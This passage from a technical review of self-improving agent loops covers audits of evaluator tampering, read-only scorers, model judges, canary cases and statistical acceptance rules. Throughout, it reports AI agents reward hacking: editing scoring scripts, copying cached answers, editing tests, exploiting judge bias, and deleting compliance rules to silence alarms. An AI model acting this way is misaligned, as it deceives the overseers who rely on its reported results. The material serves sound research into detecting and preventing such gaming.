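| Required-set completeness | Nothing that the loop requires is missing |

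An edit that replaces a computed accuracy with a perfect one just before saving it, for example, affects recording and violates representational fidelity.

Real code changes don't come with reliable labels, so Wang and colleagues planted edits in them whose labels were known. They took recorded changes from the DGM, Hyperagents and AFlow, a system that searches for better agent workflows. A language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, wrote one to five pairs of edits for each change. Both edits in a pair went in the same place and had the same apparent purpose, but only one violated an obligation. The test set has 1,765 samples in which an auditor judges a given piece of code, and 1,801 in which it has to find the tampering on its own.

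Claude Opus 5 judged given pieces of code most accurately, with 90.4% correct. Searching for the tampering was harder. In that test, Sol found 86.7% of the planted cases and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the benign edits, while GPT 5.6 Luna found 74.9% and wrongly flagged 6.3%. Wang and colleagues chose the cheaper Luna to audit real runs. The search test cost about $8 with Luna and $244 with Sol.

The audit covered the three systems above as well as ADAS, which searches for new agent designs, and ScientistOne, an automated research system. ScientistOne doesn't evolve its own harness, but its agents edit the workspace they run in.

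| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best agent | Most common role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | no ancestry available | execution (42%) |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 | evaluation (59%) |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 | recording (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 | execution (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 | evaluation (38%) |

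In the DGM and Hyperagents, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations.

### How far to trust the audit

These percentages are shares of iterations that a language model flagged, and they can be high even when little tampering occurs. Luna's false-alarm rate of 6.3% applies to each benign edit, but one iteration can contain many edits. With ten benign edits and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is

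1 − 0.937¹⁰ ≈ 48%

With fifteen, it is about 62%, close to the DGM's figure. The real false-alarm rate may be lower, because the planted benign edits closely resembled tampering and most ordinary edits don't. Luna also misses about a quarter of planted cases, which lowers the count. Still, a system that rewrites more code in each iteration gives the auditor more chances to err, which may explain part of the gap between AFlow and the others.

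The share of Luna's flags that are correct depends on how common tampering is. About 38% would be correct if one edit in twenty were tampering, and about 75% if one in five were.

Luna's labels are less reliable than its detections. Counting missed cases as errors, it named the correct role for 40.2% of the planted cases and the correct obligation for 46.0%, so the percentages for each role are rough. Luna and Sol come from the same model family and may also share assumptions about what tampering looks like. The paired design removes stylistic clues but not shared assumptions. Claude Opus 5's good results suggest that the effect is small.

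A change can violate an obligation without raising any score. Wang and colleagues deliberately left intent and benefit out of their definitions so that an auditor could check for violations by comparing the code before and after a change. An edit that drops the version number from a log entry violates provenance even if nothing reads the entry. The audit therefore doesn't show that 63.1% of the DGM's iterations involved cheating, or that the DGM's rise to 50% was false.

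Most of the findings for Hyperagents concerned evaluation, even though the official evaluator was outside the editable area. This may be because Wang and colleagues define roles by what code does, not where it is. The agents wrote their own performance trackers and checks for biased predictions, and in paper review their task was to judge papers. A fault in an agent's own tracker can misdirect later proposals without changing the official score.

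The persistence figures also call for caution. If an auditor flags a steady share of changes, rightly or wrongly, the number of findings will grow along any line of descent unless later edits remove the flagged code. Still, the figures of 5.2 and 3.5 findings show that the loops rarely removed code that Luna had flagged. This fits the earlier argument that nothing in a loop rewards removing a shortcut once the incumbent has it.

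### Putting the scorer out of reach

The simplest protection is to compute the score with a copy of the scoring code that the proposer has never been able to edit. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested this with agents that edited code to improve a model for credit risk, image classification or sentiment analysis. In about half of the runs where the scoring script was editable, the agents changed how the result was computed or reported, although nobody had told them to cheat. Scoring with an external copy that they couldn't edit reduced successful tampering to zero.

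The figure of one half may overstate the tendency to cheat, because any edit to the scoring script counted as an attempt. The experiment used two small language models and pooled results from two agent designs, which may have behaved quite differently. More capable models could tamper less often, or in ways these checks would miss.

The experiment also shows that a fixed scorer doesn't protect the test data. Atinafu and Cohen wrote scripted attacks that both altered the scoring and read test data during training. Clean scoring code stopped the altered scoring in every run but never stopped the reading of test data. Blocking access to the test data had the opposite result, and only the two defences together stopped both. Together they added 25–31% to the agents' median running time, nearly all of it from the clean scoring. In control runs where the agent made no edits, they added about 2%.

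Restricting file permissions is an easier protection. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions. These tests are canary cases, meaning that a system can pass them only by cheating. With full access to the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of such tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 on 50%. Making the tests read-only worked well against Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing them. It worked less well against models that cheated in other ways, such as recognising a particular test and returning its expected answer. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also lowered performance on the ordinary version of the benchmark. Read-only access preserved that performance.

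A self-improvement loop's official results should be read-only in the same way. The proposer can study a copy and keep its own notes, but the promotion rule should read only the original. This is easier to enforce if the candidate runs in a separate process without permission to alter the results. That separation is also more reliable than monitoring from inside the candidate's process. Atinafu and Cohen, for example, note that their file-access log could miss files read by a subprocess.

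Letting an agent edit tests can cause problems even when it isn't trying to game them. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes a coding agent that wrote a fix matching the reference solution but also edited the test files. The benchmark then applied its own test changes on top, and the two sets of edits could conflict and break the evaluation.

### What a fixed boundary costs

Keeping the evaluator fixed is much less restrictive than keeping the procedure that proposes changes fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared the full Hyperagents system with a version in which the original agent wrote every change. On held-out robotics tasks, where an agent designs the reward used to train a simulated robot, the full system had a median score of 0.372, compared with 0.213 for the restricted version. The gap in paper review was larger, 0.710 against 0.0, but the 0.0 may again reflect a failure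 to learn the answer format. Both versions had the same fixed evaluator, so the full system gained from rewriting its improvement procedure without being able to change how it was scored.

The side experiment also made the selection rule editable. Starting from a rule that chose parents at random, agents soon wrote rules that balanced high scores against less-explored candidates. Average test performance was 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the fixed rule that the researchers had designed. Each condition had only five runs and the differences were not statistically significant, so editable selection may still help, but these results give a builder little reason to take the risk.

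If the evaluator can never change, its flaws are permanent too. Zhang and colleagues found that Hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred iterations and suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be one reason. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system called RQGM, which can change its evaluator between periods of the search but not within one. Scores from different periods are then not comparable, so a builder who copies this design should rescore the incumbent whenever the evaluator changes. Someone or something other than the proposer also has to approve the new evaluator, because otherwise the proposer could get its changes accepted by making the test easier.

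### Narrow edits, audits and loops without scores

Some builders limit the form of a change as well as its location. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, the proposer returns a single structured file, and the loop ignores anything else the proposer writes. In the file, the proposer lists the failing tasks that prompted the change, gives new contents for permitted parts such as prompt templates, memory and tools, and predicts the effects. The next round checks these predictions against the results. This format makes changes easier to review, but the proposer can't add a component that the format doesn't include. Scoring still needs a separate process, because a new tool is code that runs with the candidate's permissions.

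The opposite approach is to leave nearly everything editable and audit each change. An audit as good as Luna's would delay shortcuts but not prevent them. In the earlier example, where a shortcut had probably appeared by the ninth round, an auditor that caught 74.9% of shortcuts would move that point to about the 35th round. This estimate assumes that shortcuts stay equally easy to detect, but a proposer that learns from rejections may come to favour the kinds that the auditor misses.

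At Luna's false-alarm rate, automatic rejection would also throw out almost half of all legitimate changes that contained ten edits. An audit is more useful for deciding which changes a person or a stronger model should examine before promotion.

A loop can also run without task scores, which leaves no score to tamper with. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called ELITE. In each round, ELITE makes several separate changes to the same parent, compares the resulting code, and combines the compatible changes in a new version. Fixed checks confirm that the new version runs, keeps the required interfaces and changes only permitted parts. If it fails, the parent stays in place.

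On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ELITE raised the agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The DGM reached 86.7% in the same setting, a difference of less than one task, and took 8.8 times as long. When the researchers removed the validity checks, ELITE's performance collapsed. The scores suggest that a capable model can find many improvements to a simple agent just by reading its code. But no part of the loop would detect a sensible-looking change that makes the agent worse, and this matters more once the obvious improvements run out.

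For most loops, the evidence favours running a fixed scorer in a separate process, with fixed tasks, a fixed promotion rule and read-only official results. The proposer can then edit the rest of the agent, including its own method of proposing changes, while audits concentrate on code that the scorer depends on but that has to remain editable. This setup adds some running time and rules out any better selection rule the proposer might have designed. *BenchShield* also points out that a run can stay within every boundary and still exploit a weak definition of success.

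## Using a language model as the validator

Protecting the scorer doesn't help if no script can check whether an answer is good. A coding agent's patch passes or fails its tests, but a contract review is free text, and two good reviews of the same clause may share few words. For output like this, builders usually give a second language model a written standard and ask whether the answer meets it. They can instead choose problems that have a mechanical test, as Anthropic did when it built agents that look for ways to fix safety failures in other models and used objective benchmarks to test whether each fix works.

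A bias in the judge can let candidates score higher without being more capable. For example, if the judge gives higher scores to outputs that contain a certain phrase, every candidate that uses the phrase benefits, and the proposer has to find it only once.

### A winning prompt with no rubric

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report by the engineer Vansh Wahi, covers several months of running such loops on contract analysis, compliance review and code quality. In one loop, the system being improved was a judge that rated code repositories from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. A second model rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. The selection score was the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the two sets of ratings.

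In an early prototype, the proposer replaced the rating rubric with a line of placeholder text. Without a rubric, the judge returned prose that lacked the rating fields the scoring script required. The script failed to parse this output and silently filled in a 3 for every quality. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop promoted the prompt, a mistake that only a human audit caught.

Rating everything 3 can produce a lower mean absolute error than a useful judge does, because the metric doesn't measure whether the judge can tell good code from bad. Suppose the correct ratings for five repositories are 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge rates each one a point too high. The judge ranks them perfectly but has an error of 1.0, while a constant 3 has an error of 0.6. Validation would have rejected the gutted prompt if it had counted unreadable output as a failure.

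### Four classes of failure

Wahi sorts the failures by where the evaluation went wrong: in the judge, in the scoring code around it, in the reference labels, or in what the optimised system did to exploit them.

The judge's bias was mostly toward leniency. One code library contained production passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge rated it 4 out of 5 and described the error handling as defensive. It had found the relevant code but drawn the wrong conclusion, so an instruction to read more carefully would not have helped.

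The gutted prompt is an example of a harness or metric failure. These failures can also cause good candidates to fail. After another edit, an agent returned its findings as a list instead of a single object. The findings were correct, but the scoring script crashed on the new format, and a crash either halted the run or produced a score of zero.

In the third class, the judge can compare answers with labels correctly and still cause harm because the labels are wrong. An import script marked contract clauses as compliant whenever a certain string was missing from their metadata, even if the human reviewer had described a violation. When the agent correctly reported that one agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, the judge compared its answer with the wrong label, and the loop recorded a false alarm. To prevent such alarms, the proposer deleted the tax-compliance rules from the agent's prompt.

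The last class is reward hacking, which includes the agents that copied expected answers from cached files. On a suite of 47 contract cases, an agent scored 100% by copying answers and 68.1% without file access. On five other suites, scores were 100% in the exploited runs and between 35.3% and 88.9% in the clean ones. The loop that learned to use phrasing its judge rewarded raised its score for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in precision.

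### Trying to fix the judge by rewriting its instructions

Wahi first tried to improve the code-quality judge, over six rounds on 54 repositories. At the start, the judge's score exactly matched the reference in 46.3% of cases. The figure stayed between 42.6% and 46.3% after Wahi added stricter definitions, score caps for known defects and extra verification steps. The last round changed only the output order, putting the judge's reasons before its score, and exact agreement rose to 51.9%. Wahi's explanation is that a model that writes the score first then produces reasons for it.

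The result is plausible but rests on very few cases. The final prompt matched the reference on 28 of 54 repositories, up from 25 at the start, and each round was run only once. Engineers had rated only 15 of the 54, and a model calibrated on those ratings labelled the rest. The final prompt agreed with the reference on 80% of the 15 repositories used for tuning, which implies only about 41% agreement on the other 39.

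### PROCTOR

Wahi's eventual remedy, a system called PROCTOR, leaves the model judge in place but takes away its power to approve a change alone. It divides the work among four roles:

- The Orchestrator runs evaluations, handles files and applies changes. No other role has tools.
- The Critic diagnoses failed training cases and may not write prompt text.
- The Optimizer drafts a patch from the diagnosis but can't test or apply it.
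- The Teacher, a model judge, grades the text of the patch for generality, structure, conciseness and whether the agent could follow it.

Before the Teacher sees a patch, the Orchestrator runs four mechanical checks. A patch may add at most one example and normally make at most two edits to the instructions. It may not contain instructions for the agent to read files, browse or run commands. The patched prompt must still parse and keep its declared output format. Failing any check blocks the patch, regardless of the Teacher's assessment.

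Wahi states the acceptance rule formally. Let S be the current prompt, p a patch, and S ⊕ p the patched prompt. M(p) is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check, T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves, and R is the measured pass rate on the training cases. The Orchestrator applies the patch only if

M(p) ∧ T(p) = 1

and keeps it after rerunning the training cases only if

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S)

The Teacher can therefore veto a change but can't approve one alone. The rule still depends on a model judge in the free-form contract suites, where R consists of the judge's verdicts on whether each output meets a written assertion. A short edit that added words the judge tends to reward could pass the mechanical checks and raise R, and only the Teacher's veto could then stop it. The rule also accepts ties, which lets in many worthless changes when scores are noisy.

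The Orchestrator splits each suite of at least 20 cases once into training and held-out cases, and the held-out cases stay fixed for the whole run. The other roles never see the held-out cases, and the Orchestrator reads only the overall pass rate on them. It warns of overfitting if the training score rises and the held-out score does not, but the acceptance rule does not use the held-out score. On the largest suite, one run gained 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the one result that supports a claim of generalisation, but the support is slight because the held-out gain is only two cases.

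Agents under test run in a sandbox with no file tools or cached results. This stopped the copying, but one agent's prompt included an instruction to read a reference file, and four cases timed out while the agent kept trying. Adding an instruction below the original one to skip the file fixed two of these cases. Moving the new instruction above the original and stating that it took priority fixed all four.

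### Canary cases

PROCTOR's last defence came from a mistake in the 47-case suite. One case required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. An agent that read the contract honestly would not give that answer, so passing the case exposed the agents that had copied from cached files. Wahi now recommends planting such a canary case in every suite and auditing any perfect score before the loop promotes anything.

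A canary detects copying from the agent's result, so it also covers routes to the answers that nobody has thought of. It requires one extra case. An agent that copied selectively could avoid detection by failing the canary on purpose. A canary also wouldn't detect flattery of the judge, because using the right vocabulary doesn't give the agent the impossible answer.

If a canary is among the training cases, the Critic will treat it as a failure to repair, and the Optimizer may change the agent's prompt so that it reports full stops. The agent could then pass the canary without having seen the answers, and its prompt would be worse. Builders should keep canaries out of the feedback and check them separately from the pass rate.

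### What the safeguards caught

Over about 50 iterations on ten suites, Wahi recorded 13 rejections and reversals.

| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| Patch told the agent to use tools | 3 |
| Too many new examples | 2 |
| Rubric replaced by a placeholder | 1 |
| Canary case passed | 1 |

The Teacher approved all six changes that lowered the pass rate, including one that cut it from 88.9% to 33.3% on one suite. It reviews each patch without results from running it, so it can't measure the patch's effect.

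The total of 13 overstates what the gates prevented. The placeholder entry is the gutted prompt, which the loop had promoted. The two patches with too many examples seem to reflect a mismatch in the rules, because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three examples while the check allowed one. Of the ten remaining events, six came from rerunning the tests.

PROCTOR still has several weaknesses. The Optimizer gets up to three attempts to satisfy the Teacher and retains the earlier objections, so a patch accepted on the third attempt may be a real improvement or may only fit those objections better. The scan for tool instructions finds only phrasings on its list. PROCTOR also has no mechanical safeguard against a judge that ranks harms in the wrong order. One judge failed an agent for reporting an illegal 36-month term instead of a stray semicolon.

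The report describes one author's experience with one family of models. The suites had 9 to 100 cases, most pass rates came from a single run, and the systems are internal, so nobody else can reproduce the figures. The report also doesn't compare the results with those of a loop that lacked the safeguards. It is good evidence that these failures occur in practice, but it can't establish how common they are or how much PROCTOR reduces them.

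### Proposers that write their own tests

Some loops also let the proposer write the tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that play Atari games, along with tests for those programs. The models could revise both over ten rounds. The researchers measured real performance in a separate evaluation that the models never saw.

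The seven models produced 35 final programs across five games. Every program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on its own tests, but fifteen played worse than random. GPT-5.5's programs had perfect scores on their own tests in all five games, although its Pong program lost by the maximum margin. Some programs never learned to play, while others learned and then got worse. In one Breakout run, the game score fell from 17.6 points to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the results on the program's own tests were near-perfect.

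Part of this gap arose because the hidden evaluation changed how the games responded, for example by sometimes repeating an action, and a model couldn't have tested for a change it had no information about. This difficulty is realistic, though, because a proposer rarely has full information about the conditions in which people will use its work.

Guo and colleagues separately tried two stricter rules for the tests in Breakout. One allowed only edits that made the tests harder, though a harder test can still measure the wrong thing. The other required each program to beat a trivial baseline. Each rule lowered the average final score for four of the six models.

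They also give a general limit on any gate that uses only what the proposer can see. Let P₊ be the distribution of that evidence when a candidate is no worse than the incumbent, and P₋ the distribution when it is worse. A gate accepts if the evidence falls in some set E. It wrongly rejects with probability α = 1 − P₊(E) and wrongly accepts with probability β = P₋(E), so

α + β = 1 − [P₊(E) − P₋(E)] ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

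where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If TV is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so one of them is at least 40%. When a program and its tests share the same misunderstanding, good and bad candidates produce similar evidence and TV is small.

Guo and colleagues' remedy, SEAL, adds a hidden audit that the proposer can't write or inspect. If the incumbent scores b on the audit and the candidate scores c, SEAL accepts the candidate when

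c ≥ b − max(δ, ρ|b|)

where δ and ρ set how large a drop it tolerates. The proposer learns only whether SEAL accepted the change. In Breakout, SEAL raised the average final score for all six models. Across three other games, it improved the result in 9 of 12 comparisons and tied in two.

It is less clear how much of this came from the outside evidence. With the same number of proposals for each method, four models averaged 7.7 points in Breakout without protection, 13.9 with a gate that relied on the model's own tests but could reject a candidate and restore the incumbent, and 15.4 with SEAL. Most of the gain in that comparison therefore came from being able to reject changes at all. The hidden audit can also be wrong. In one run it accepted a program that scored higher on the audit but lower in the real evaluation, then rejected all 19 later candidates.

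### How well models judge proposals

PROCTOR's Teacher has to estimate the value of a change from its description. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures a related skill by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Ten researchers rated proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and rated them at least 2 points apart on a five-point scale.

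Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The rest were close to chance, even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks. With 92 overlapping pairs, the uncertainty is roughly 10 points either way, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. On 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same question, hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 points.

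A judge with 60% accuracy would protect a loop poorly. Suppose a third of proposed changes are real improvements, and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones. It would correctly accept 20% of all changes and wrongly accept about 27%, so most accepted changes would not be real improvements. At 77% accuracy, about 63% of them would be. Research proposals are unusually hard to judge, and a model may do much better on a contract clause with a clear standard. But a loop optimises its changes against the judge, which TASTE doesn't allow, so the judge's accuracy could also be lower in a loop.

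### Having a model write the test

A model can also write a program to judge candidates. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a task and its starting environment and writes such a program before any candidate exists. Unlike in the Atari experiment, the solver has no part in writing the test.

Veritas gives a coding agent three aids. The first is a header containing a list of the evidence the verifier will receive and an instruction to trust the final state of the environment over anything the solver wrote. For example, if a solver claims to have cancelled a booking, the verifier should check the database. The second is a library of 19,603 rules covering professional requirements that a task may leave unstated. The third is a set of nine short principles for avoiding checks that are too strict or too loose.

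One task was to write a program that locates damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. An ordinary coding agent wrote a verifier that checked only whether the program returned a valid position, so the verifier accepted a placeholder that always returned the centre of the plate. Veritas simulated damage at three known points and required an answer within 3 cm, and the placeholder failed this test.

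Zhang and colleagues compared the verdicts with those of official tests, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts and p_e is the share expected by chance. A verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0, however common that verdict is. Every missing verdict also counted as wrong, which would have exposed the gutted prompt.

With the same underlying model, Veritas scored 0.79 on customer-service tasks, 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.47 on Terminal-Bench and 0.55 on a set of scientific tasks, each 0.03 to 0.08 above the best of seven ordinary coding agents. The lead is small, since rerunning one of those agents with an unchanged set-up moved its score by 0.08. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, the ordinary agent did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks with usable results.

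Most errors came from verifiers being too strict. On Terminal-Bench, they rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Wrongly rejecting some improvements does less harm to a loop than false promotions, which later versions inherit. But if a verifier rejects correct work because it accepts only one particular answer, the loop will favour candidates that produce that answer.

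Tests written by people also have serious flaws. Zhang and colleagues removed one piece at a time from the reference solutions of DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and on 36 of 106 tasks the official tests still gave full marks to an incomplete version. The model judge used for all 500 tasks of another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, changed its verdict on identical input in 72 tasks and rejected a correct paraphrase in 47. A generated program is a sensible choice when the final state shows whether the work is done. Model judges remain useful for questions of meaning that no program can settle, provided someone regularly compares their verdicts with human ones.

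Zhang and colleagues have not yet used their verifiers inside a self-improvement loop. In such a loop, a proposer would have many rounds to find what a generated test fails to check, as it would with any fixed test.

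## Setting the bar for acceptance

A test that nobody can tamper with is still noisy. In the 250-task example, a worthless change beats the incumbent almost half the time, so a validator that accepts any gain will promote many such changes. A higher bar blocks more of them, but it also blocks real improvements, most of which are small. The right bar depends on how noisy the scores are, which a builder can measure before the loop starts.

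### Measuring the noise

Zeng and colleagues divide the variance of a reported score into two parts. Evaluation noise, σ², is the variation between repeated tests of the same finished agent. Run-to-run variance, τ², is the variation in true quality between agents from separate runs of the same loop. If a loop runs once and tests its final agent once, the score has variance σ² + τ².

To estimate evaluation noise and run-to-run variation, they ran seven methods at least eight times on each model and benchmark they covered, and tested every final agent at least eight times. The standard deviation of the evaluation noise, σ, ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 points and was largest on Terminal-Bench. The run-to-run standard deviation, τ, ranged from 0 to 12.3 points.

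Only σ matters for judging one particular agent. Someone comparing two loop designs has to deal with τ as well, because each run of a design produces a different agent. To detect a true margin Δ between two designs 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, each design needs

N ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ² + τ²) / Δ²

independent runs. Across 171 results in nine papers, the median margin between a new method and its strongest competitor was 3.4 points. A single run on Terminal-Bench typically has a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, so detecting that margin there takes 23 runs per method. On SpreadsheetBench it takes 5. None of the 171 results came with a variance estimate. With one run per method, a results table for Terminal-Bench would identify the best of four methods 33% of the time, against 25% for a random guess.

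Most of the variance on Terminal-Bench is evaluation noise, so testing each final agent many times would cut the number of runs required from 23 to about 3.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether common selection rules could pick the better of two skills, and none did better than chance. They ran 100 skills 8 to 15 times on each of 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. They gave each selector only the first one or two runs and used the remaining runs to measure true quality. Choosing the higher-scoring skill was correct 49.7% of the time. The selection rules of GEPA and the SkillOpt variant were correct 48.6% of the time, and three kinds of language-model judge, which had access to the full record of a run, were correct 45% to 49% of the time. One or two runs is very little evidence, so a validator that averages over hundreds of tasks should do better, but many agent loops have only a few dozen tasks.

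The selectors might also have failed because there was nothing good to select. To test this, the researchers had a model write 100 skills from 10 training tasks and ran each skill 16 times on each of 10 other tasks. The average skill succeeded 49.2% of the time, while the best skill for each task averaged 61.8%. Much of that difference is luck, because the best of 100 noisy results looks good even if all the skills are equal. After allowing for this, a real advantage of about 3.3 points remained. One skill also beat the average by 8.3 points across all 10 tasks, but with 160 runs per skill, luck alone could produce a lead nearly that large. So real improvements were available, but they were about the size of the noise in a single test.

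### Three sources of false promotion

Sun and colleagues trace false promotions to three features of a loop. Two of these are picking the best of several candidates, which favours the luckiest, and testing many times. If each worthless candidate has a 5% chance of passing and results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 19% in a round of four such candidates and 98% over 80. Both problems would occur even if the validator used new tasks for every candidate, and standard statistical corrections deal with them by adjusting for the number of tests.

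Adaptation is harder to correct for. A proposer might learn that the incumbent fails tasks 17 and 203, then write a rule that fixes those two tasks and helps with no others. Ordinary statistical tests are valid only if whoever chose the candidate had not looked at the tasks, which isn't true here. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't help, because a proposer with full logs could overfit on its second attempt. The acceptance rules below differ mainly in which of these three problems they control.

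### A test for each decision

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, compares the usual "keep it if the score went up" rule to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and reports the winners. PACE replaces it with a betting test. The test starts with a stake of 1 and considers only tasks on which the candidate and the incumbent disagree. Each win for the candidate multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the stake doesn't grow on average, since

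(1.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1

A theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance that such a stake ever reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20. PACE promotes the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20 and rejects it if the tasks run out first. Because the limit covers the whole run, the loop can check after each task and stop early without raising the error rate.

In the 250-task example, a candidate passes if it wins the first eight disagreements. One that is still undecided at the 25th disagreement needs 19 wins. With 25 disagreements, a candidate with no real gain passes about 2.8% of the time, so 80 such candidates would produce about two false promotions. This bar also rejects some real improvements. A candidate with a real gain of 5 points passes about 67% of the time, and one with a real gain of 1 point passes only about 7% of the time.

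ZayxShawn tested the PACE rule on small Qwen2.5 models while a second model edited their prompts. The same 40 maths problems were used to decide whether to accept each edit, and 120 separate problems were used to audit each decision. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was known to be a large improvement. Accepting any gain led to about three promotions per run, and the audit found no improvement in 30% to 42% of them. PACE made only one promotion per run, and it was the correct one. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules raised accuracy by about 57 points. For the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE raised it by 74 points with little variation between runs, while accepting any gain raised it by an average of 54 points and results varied widely.

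When there was no large improvement to find and the model's answers were somewhat random, accepting any gain led to 13 to 21 promotions per run. Between 72% and 100% of these were false according to the audit, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE made less than one promotion per run. The experiments were small, with three to five runs each. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did about as well as PACE. The main advantage of the betting test is that it can stop early. In the experiment with the harmful instruction, it used about 18% fewer evaluations than accepting any gain.

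PACE's 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so errors still add up over a long run. The proof also assumes that a worthless candidate wins each disagreement with probability at most one half. A proposer that has adapted its changes to the same tasks can violate that assumption, and ZayxShawn treats protection against adaptation as an experimental finding, not a result of the theorem.

### One error budget for the whole run

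Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set a limit on the entire run instead. Their framework (SGM) replaces the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required with statistical evidence. The builder chooses a total error budget δ, such as 5%, and gives each test a share of it. If the number of tests is known in advance, the builder can split the budget evenly. For an open-ended run, test number k can receive

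δ / [k(k + 1)]

which never adds up to more than δ. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the probability of any false promotion in the whole run is at most δ.

In the 250-task example, splitting 0.05 evenly over 80 tests gives each test about 0.06%, so a candidate needs to win at least 21 of the 25 disagreements. Under the declining schedule, it needs 18 wins in the first test and 24 in the last.

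The guarantee holds only if the loop finalizes the candidate before drawing fresh examples to judge it. Wu and colleagues did this with an image classifier, drawing 25,000 examples at random for each decision, which is more than most agent builders can obtain. The first candidate was right and the incumbent wrong on 3,941 examples, while the reverse was true on 954, so the loop promoted the candidate. The second had gained 0.4 points on development data, but on the fresh examples it won 401 disagreements and lost 405, so the loop kept the incumbent. In a later audit on 12,804 other images, the second candidate's advantage was 0.04 points.

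Simulation results are mixed on whether the limit on the whole run justifies the extra evaluations. In one set, a loop adjusted a numerical integration routine. Promoting whatever did better on eight trial problems led to at least one false promotion in 76.5% of runs. SGM had none in 2,000 runs and a slightly higher final success rate (77.7% versus 75.8%), but it used 8.9 times as many evaluations. A separate 5% test for each candidate also had no false promotions and used fewer evaluations than SGM.

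### A guarantee that survives reuse

REUSE, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, keeps a limit on the whole run but lets the loop test every candidate on the same tasks. It starts from a paired sign test. Let n₊ be the number of tasks that the candidate passes and the incumbent fails, and let M be the total number of disagreements. If the candidate is no better, it wins each disagreement with probability at most one half, so the p-value is

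π = P(Bin(M, ½) ≥ n₊)

This is the chance of getting at least n₊ heads in M fair coin tosses.

To control adaptation, REUSE lets the proposer learn only which candidate the loop promoted in each round, if any. A round with four candidates therefore has five possible outcomes. If everything else that shapes the search is fixed (the starting system, the development data and the proposer's random choices), the decisions so far determine which candidates come next. In principle, someone could draw a tree of every candidate the loop might produce before looking at any validation tasks.

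Every comparison in that tree is an ordinary, valid test, because the tree does not depend on the validation tasks. The tasks determine which path the loop takes through the tree, and if no test in the tree gives a false positive, no test on that path does either. We can therefore account for adaptation by correcting for the number of tests in the tree, although that number is very large.

Before round t, the loop can have made p promotions in

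C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ

different ways, where K is the number of candidates per round and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds with a promotion. Each of these histories leads to K new comparisons. REUSE gives each comparison the error budget

δ(t, p) = α × 1/[t(t + 1)] × 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] / [C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

The last part divides by the number of comparisons, so all the comparisons at a given t and p together use α times the two middle fractions. The values of 1/[t(t + 1)] sum to 1 over all t, and the other fraction sums to 1 over all p, so the total never exceeds α. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a real improvement in the population score.

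Sun and colleagues' version splits each comparison's budget equally between the sign test and a lower bound on the size of the gain. The sum of these bounds is a certified minimum for the total improvement.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions. First, the validation tasks must be a random sample from the distribution the builder cares about and must have had no influence on the proposer, the development data or the starting system. A public benchmark may violate this assumption if the proposer's language model was trained on it. Second, the tasks must influence the search only through the promotion decisions. A visible score would break this assumption, as would an engineer who rewrote the proposer's instructions after reading the results.

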